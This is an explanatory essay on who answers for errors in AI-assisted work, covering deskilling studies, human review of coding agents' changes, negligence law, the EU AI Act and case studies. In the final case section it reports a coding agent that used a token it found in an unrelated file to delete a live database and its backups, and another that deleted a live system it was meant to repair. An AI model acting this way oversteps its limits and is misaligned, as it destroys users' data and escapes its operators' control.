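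In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload could explain the fall in adenoma detection. He also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, or had merely changed their habits. Either cause is equally bad for a patient whose adenoma is missed, but the remedies differ, since doctors could correct a habit fairly quickly, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

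A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

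| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before the AI, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent estimate in the Polish study was 0.69, which is below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths and a smaller loss remains possible.

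The evidence is weaker for the inexperienced doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They had also gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden a decline.

The two colonoscopy studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm from AI may fade once doctors stop using it. That is only partly reassuring, because most workplaces that adopt AI don't plan to give it up, and their staff still have to catch what it misses.

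Spotting polyps that the AI has missed takes much the same skill as finding them without AI. If doctors lose that skill by relying on AI, they could become worse at checking it even while their clinic's results improve. There is little direct evidence so far that clinicians lose skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for such evidence and found only the Polish study.

Clinics can look for the problem before there is a firm answer. Zhou's unit monitors each doctor's detection rate and inspection time, and has steps to help those with low detection rates. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors maintain their competence as well as how they acquire it. A consulting firm could occasionally have its analysts estimate a growth rate without the agent to see whether their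 estimates are getting worse.

### Who reads the code that agents write

Software projects leave unusually detailed records because platforms such as GitHub log who commented on a proposed change and when someone accepted it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined the history of 2,860 public projects that had received changes from both AI agents and people.

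In mid-2025, projects accepted more than half of the agents' changes with no recorded human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for changes that people wrote. The median time before a project accepted an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, still less than the roughly eight hours for human changes. Developers seem to have become more careful with agents after their initial enthusiasm, although half of the agents' changes received no review comments.

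It is harder to tell who reviewed the changes. The next table averages across projects over the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones, so its figures for unreviewed changes are higher than those for February 2026.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
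| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues consider it defensible to treat an agent as either the author of a change or a tool, but the choice affects how many changes count as independently reviewed. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is a tool, that person was reviewing their own work, and the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. Treating the agent as a tool makes more sense when the question is who answers for the result. The developer who ran the agent is in the analyst's position, and a client would not regard the analyst's own reading of her report as a second opinion.

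Comparing different projects can also mislead. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent changes. But in projects with changes from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' changes and 35% of the people's had no recorded review. Many of the reviewers were AI systems, but the paper's counts imply that similar shares of the changes in these projects had at least one human reviewer, about 30% for agents and 31% for people.

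About a quarter of the humans' comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% of their comments on human changes. A person who gives such an instruction may have read the change carefully or not at all. The records also miss careful reading when a developer reads every line and accepts the change without comment.

Projects also seem to choose which changes to read. In the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' sample that accepted some changes unreviewed, nobody reviewed 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of their changes to tests. This resembles the Swedish practice of sending low-risk mammograms to one reader, except that these changes had no reader and no trial has confirmed that their risk is low. Tests are also an odd thing to leave unreviewed, because developers rely on them to catch later mistakes, and a weak test can let defects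 go unnoticed for years.

### Do reviewers get used to the agents?

The analyst gradually stopped opening sources as the agent kept being right. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change in 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

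Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, which is close to automation complacency. They point out that approval of human code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the same pattern would appear if the agents improved and the people did not. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not directly measure the code's quality.

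The drop in comments is also inconclusive. Reviewers have less to complain about in changes they approve, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this probably reflects a longer queue more than longer reading. To separate habituation from justified trust, researchers would have to track how many known defects the same reviewers caught over time.

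Other studies of review effort have had different results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes generally received more comments and faster acceptance than human changes, but the overall differences were negligible.

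### What happens after the code goes in

If lighter review let many more defects through, more bug fixes should follow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested this with data from one company. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. Defects should not lead to new features, so people who used AI were apparently busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

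*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) also found little sign of extra damage from AI coding agents. Developers reversed changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32% less often than human changes in the same projects.

These results are good evidence that agents aren't causing large numbers of obvious failures, but weaker evidence about silent defects, because people only fix or reverse mistakes they notice. People may also give agents easier work, which would make the agents' record look better.

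Scanning the code directly depends less on what people notice. Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checks on more than 300,000 AI-written changes and found that 22.7% of the problems those changes introduced were still in the latest version of the code. Some were security or correctness problems, and others were only poor style. People leave problems in their code too, so the figure doesn't show that delegating made the code worse.

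### What workers say about their own effort

Surveys can cover jobs that leave no such records. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). According to the summary in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking.

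This fits the pattern in the experiments, but it doesn't show that confidence caused the drop in effort. People may give AI their easier tasks, which need less thought and where confidence in AI is more justified. Less effort also doesn't always make the result worse. Someone who stops retyping figures and spends part of the saved time checking them may do a better job with less work.

Self-reports are least reliable for the lapses that matter most here, because people who have grown complacent may not notice the change. The analyst might sincerely say in a survey that she reviews her reports carefully, even if she no longer does. Comparing workers' answers may also reveal little about who checks more, as in the coding experiment with silent defects.

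### What people want to hand over

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered nine everyday or work tasks. The most common answers were "a lot" (26%) and "a moderate amount" (26%), while 16% were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount". Travel and communication were the most popular areas to delegate, and mental health the least. For work tasks, the average answer was close to "a moderate amount", and only 11% wanted the AI to do everything.

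Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate. People also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared life would become less fulfilling. A task's effect on the well-being of people they cared about made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. This is a little worrying, because the people affected by a mistake are often not the ones who delegated the task.

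The researchers conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps control of important decisions. Some participants described this, such as one who wanted an agent to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. However, of the written answers the researchers could classify, only 8.8% explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say, and 3.3% asked for sources, reasons or proof that the AI had done the job. Far more asked for help with the task (66%) or for the AI to carry it out (48%). Many participants may have assumed they would stay in control, but an agent built only to satisfy explicit requests would give them few ways to check its work.

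The tasks were hypothetical, and most participants already knew AI well and used it often. Their answers show what experienced users think they want before an agent has made a serious mistake on their behalf. The survey also covered how far the AI should take the lead, but not who should be responsible for the result. A person can want an AI to lead and still expect to take the blame.

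## Who answers when the person signing cannot properly check

The strongest objection to holding the signer responsible for AI-assisted work is that they may not have had a fair chance to check it. Organisations decide how much output a person has to approve, how fast and with which tool, and they can demand signatures at a pace that makes checking impossible. If the signer then takes the blame for an error, the organisation has saved money on checking and passed the risk to the signer.

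Suppose a reviewer must approve 200 AI outputs a day, such as decisions on insurance claims, and needs ten minutes to check each one properly. That is more than 33 hours of work. In eight hours without a break, she can properly check 48 outputs, just under a quarter. If she divides her time equally among all 200, each gets 2 minutes and 24 seconds. Even if she worked twice as fast, she would check fewer than half of them properly. To have every output properly checked, the firm needs at least five reviewers or far fewer outputs.

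Her manager could have done this sum before she started. Her situation also differs from that of the consulting analyst, who had one report to sign and could have opened the source in a minute.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in the reviewer's position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what happened.

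One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply that carried heat away, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

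The operators made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. But the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. The control room's designers had also left the operators without the one reading they needed. Someone who approves AI decisions from a summary screen can make the same kind of mistake by acting sensibly on wrong information.

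The safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car had more control. In 2018 the car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while that software was driving. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and police thought she was probably streaming a television show. A prosecutor decided the company was not criminally liable, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

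A person in a moral crumple zone can still be partly at fault. Vasquez could have watched the road, but people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber gave her that job and ran the car with its automatic emergency braking turned off.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered none. Elish thinks it mattered that the public heard about this only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. After an accident with an AI agent, it is probably wise to find out who set the deadline and chose the tool before naming the person who clicked "approve".

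### Why adding a human can fail

Lawmakers who worry about AI mistakes often require a human to take part in each decision. Many such rules rest on what *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls the "MABA-MABA trap", the faulty assumption that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, for example if a slow reviewer holds up a fast system and then defers to it anyway.

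Adding a human reviewer can also reduce errors but leave too many. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud and to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong when a human had reviewed them. The state then promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud, but if reviewers did no better than before, they would wrongly accuse nearly as many people as they correctly caught.

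Liability rules can reward a company for including a powerless human. If courts tend to blame whoever made the final decision, a developer faces less legal risk selling software that advises a doctor than software that makes the diagnosis. Crootof and colleagues mention a rare exception, IDx-DR, which comes with malpractice insurance because it diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor.

They suggest that it can be legitimate to hold the human responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. This test is useful because a person can fail it in different ways. The reviewer with 200 outputs doesn't have the time, and the operators at Three Mile Island didn't have the information. A doctor can lack the power to decide even when the decision is officially theirs. In many US states, doctors must consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids.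 The company behind it says its score doesn't replace their judgment, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution. People who can only click "approve", like the drone pilots with a single option, have no power.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also finds that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers in Britain and the EU to avoid "scapegoating" the person involved.

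US railway regulators take a more practical approach by expecting companies to write down their assumptions about human performance, so that these can later be compared with experience. A firm that had to write "one person will check 200 outputs a day, at ten minutes each" would probably notice that this adds up to more than 33 hours of work a day.

### The cost of care and the expected harm

Courts decide whether someone was negligent by asking what a reasonably careful person would have done. One well-known way to answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution even though

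B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, only that part counts.

For the consulting analyst, the burden of opening the source was a minute of her time, worth perhaps $2. If there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the key growth figure was wrong, and an unnecessary warehouse would cost the client $5 million, the expected loss was $5,000. She would therefore have been negligent not to open the source, even if the agent was extremely reliable.

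For the reviewer's calculation, suppose also that 5% of the 200 outputs contain an error, each undetected error costs someone $1,000, an hour of checking costs $60, and a ten-minute check always finds the error.

| What someone checks | Cost of checking per day | Errors that get through | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 48 outputs chosen at random | $480 | 7.6 | $7,600 |
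| The 48 riskiest outputs, which contain 6 of the errors | $480 | 4 | $4,000 |
| All 200 outputs | $2,000 | 0 | $0 |

Even if the reviewer picks the riskiest outputs, checking the rest would cost the firm another $1,520 a day and prevent $4,000 of harm. By Hand's measure, the firm is negligent if it doesn't hire more people. If an error cost only $200, the extra checking would prevent just $800 of harm, and the firm could reasonably leave those outputs unchecked.

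The reviewer can't hire anyone, and checking everything would take her 33 hours a day, so she can't be negligent for failing to do it. But choosing the riskiest outputs to check takes her no extra time and nearly halves the expected harm, so she could be negligent if she instead checked whatever was at the top of the pile. The formula gives different results for the firm and the reviewer because they can take different precautions.

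Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and few firms know their error rate well enough to try. The comparison still helps because it shows which facts to ask for. A firm that never measured how often its AI was wrong can't easily claim that checking wasn't worth the money.

### When the reviewer cannot see what the AI sees

More time would solve the problem with 200 outputs, but a reviewer could not check some outputs even with a week. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Htin gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns of pixels that no human eye can detect. If the hospital asks a doctor to verify the result by looking at the scan, the doctor can't see the pattern that needs checking. The burden of the precaution, B, "effectively approaches infinity". Hand's formula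 then either breaks down or implies that the doctor was not negligent, however serious the harm.

This is right about looking at the scan, but other precautions carry an ordinary burden. The hospital can test the tool beforehand on patients whose diagnosis it already knows, and the doctor can order a biopsy before operating. An infinite burden for one precaution therefore excuses the doctor from that precaution only. It also gives the hospital more reason to test the tool, because the hospital knows that the doctor's signature adds little protection.

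Htin proposes to define B through duties that a court could check:

- **Deployers**, the organisations that put an AI system to use, would have to design the work around what people can do and train them for the system's failures. A judge might have to write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score, for instance.
- **Developers** would have to show that their systems are robust. If an AI caused a harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
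- **Both** would have to monitor the system after its release and report failures.

Part of the reasoning is that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should bear the liability. If a system is hard to check, its developer can fix that once, whereas thousands of users would each have to struggle with it.

The proposal is attractive mainly because it puts duties on the people with the most control. Its weak point is that it relies heavily on documents, so a developer might complete every form in a risk standard and still sell a tool that nobody can supervise. Some of the suggested aids may also help less than hoped. Htin wants systems to show when they are uncertain, but pathologists have followed wrong predictions that an AI had clearly marked as low-confidence.

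### Employers, deployers and vendors

The law already spreads responsibility beyond the signer. Under vicarious liability, a client may recover the price of a warehouse from an analyst's firm, even though the analyst could never pay it from her salary.

But this kind of liability depends on the employee having done wrong. If a court decides that the overloaded reviewer did all she reasonably could, the client has to argue that the firm itself was negligent in setting the quota, or that it broke its contract. Either argument may succeed, so the firm may still be liable even if the reviewer is not. In some professions, the individual remains responsible whatever workload the firm sets. A lawyer, for example, must personally read the cases cited in a court filing.

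The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating how deployers treat the people who oversee AI systems. Crootof and her colleagues objected that the 2021 draft made developers design systems for human oversight but required the organisations using them only to follow the instruction manual, so nobody had to train the overseer or give her any authority. The final Act fixed much of this in Article 26, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

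Deployers don't have to comply yet. The duty was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and reports that the oversight obligations are unchanged. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

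The duty will also have limits once it applies. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not advice on where to build a warehouse. The Act sets no maximum workload, although an employer that gave one person 200 credit decisions a day would have trouble explaining how it had supported her. A fine for the employer would not compensate the people whose applications she wrongly rejected.

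AI vendors commonly use their contracts to push risk onto customers. The vendor typically tells users to check the output, promises nothing about its accuracy, and caps what it will pay at the past few months' fees. Under such a cap, the analyst's firm might recover only a few hundred dollars towards the cost of a warehouse.

The vendor's terms have limits. They bind only the people who agreed to them, and the warehouse client never did, so the terms can't take away any claim the client has against the firm. In England, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions of negligence have to be reasonable. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that a deployer can't use a contract to transfer its legal duties to the vendor.

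Victims of faulty software may also have a claim against its maker. Htin notes that under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that an AI system caused the harm if the system is too complex for the victim to prove that it did. But the directive protects individuals who suffer injury, property damage or data loss, so it does not cover a company whose only loss is the money it spent on an unnecessary warehouse.

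### Who paid in three cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt C$812 for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares, which Air Canada refused to honour. Medsker and Virmani (2026) recount in *The accountability vacuum* that the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" and denied responsibility for it, an argument the tribunal rejected. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so the airline could not blame one. If an employee had clicked "approve" on each answer, the airline might have blamed that person, although it would probably still have had to pay.

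The second case closely resembles the analyst's. In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report on the welfare system under a contract worth about A$440,000. An academic, Chris Rudge, noticed that it cited research that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to refund the final instalment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed.

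Here the firm answered to its client only in part, and only because an outsider checked the references after the department had published the report. A partial refund is also based on what the client paid, which may have little to do with the harm, and a refund of half the analyst's fee would not satisfy her client.

In the third case, the people who suffered most of the damage also did most of the repairs. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he describes what happened on 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It looked for another way in, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds at Railway,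 the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume contained the live database and its recent backups.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the company eventually recovered the data.

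Crane blames Cursor for a safeguard that failed, and Railway for deleting data without asking for confirmation and for storing backups in the same place as the original. In a reply, *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, genxjamerican argues that Crane left himself out of the blame. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but his team had used the broadest kind, and Railway's documentation described its backups as still under development. Crane says that he didn't know what the token could do and that Railway gave no warning. Crane, Cursor and Railway all contributed, which makes this a good example of the abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes.

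The agent's "confession" listed the rules it had broken, but it adds little. It may not reflect why the agent acted, and it did not restore any bookings.

Nobody can review an action that takes nine seconds, so the only useful checks came earlier, when people decided what the agent could access. Medsker and Virmani describe a similar case from December 2025, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system it was supposed to repair, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented it. That is true at the moment of deletion, but somebody could have restricted the permissions beforehand, as they recommend. Amazon required two people to approve such changes when engineers made them, but had not extended the rule to agents.

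These cases can't show who usually pays. People heard about them because the harm was easy to see and someone was willing to publicise it, while firms that settle quietly leave no public record. Crane also had an interest in how readers saw his company. None of the three cases led to a ruling on whether an individual signer was to blame. Payment and blame can fall on different people. After the Uber crash, the company settled with the victim's family, but it was the driver who was convicted of a crime.

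### Refusing, escalating and disclosing

One reply to the whole objection is that the reviewer can refuse to sign, tell a manager that the quota is impossible, or state what she did not check. On this view, the firm is to blame for the quota, but she is still to blame for signing as if she had checked the work properly.

Disclosure is usually the easiest of the three. She can't check all 200 outputs, but she can take a minute to write, "I checked these 48 and not the other 152." Whoever relies on the outputs can then decide what to do about the rest. If she marks all 200 as reviewed, the impossible workload doesn't excuse the false statement, because she could have avoided making it. If her manager deletes the note before sending the outputs on, most of the responsibility moves to the manager.

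Escalating works only if somebody listens, but it is still worth doing in writing because the firm can't later say it didn't know. In Hand's terms, a written warning is a small burden on the reviewer, and the person who can hire more staff learns from it how likely the harm is.

Refusing to sign is realistic for people who are hard to replace or who have a professional body behind them. A licensed engineer who won't seal an unchecked design can point to the rules on responsible charge, and the employer can't ask an unlicensed colleague to seal it instead. A claims reviewer on a temporary contract has no such protection. If she refuses, the firm may give her 200 outputs to somebody else the same day, and the customers will be no safer. Whistleblower laws protect some people who report crimes or dangers, but a complaint about an unrealistic quota may not qualify.

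Some software gives her no way to do any of this. If the only button on the screen is "approve" and she must click it to continue, she can't record a doubt. Medsker and Virmani argue that the system itself must include a real power to refuse. The person needs to know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether the action can be undone, and she needs enough time to think. The agent must also be unable to proceed without her consent, because a policy allowing staff to reject any output is worth little if the agent has already acted.

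How much we can fairly ask of her also depends on what is at stake. Few people would expect her to give up her job to prevent late refunds for damaged luggage. But if the 200 outputs were decisions about cancer treatment, she ought to refuse to sign for any she hadn't checked, even if she faced serious consequences for refusing. If she gave in and signed, the managers who put her in that position would be more to blame than she would.
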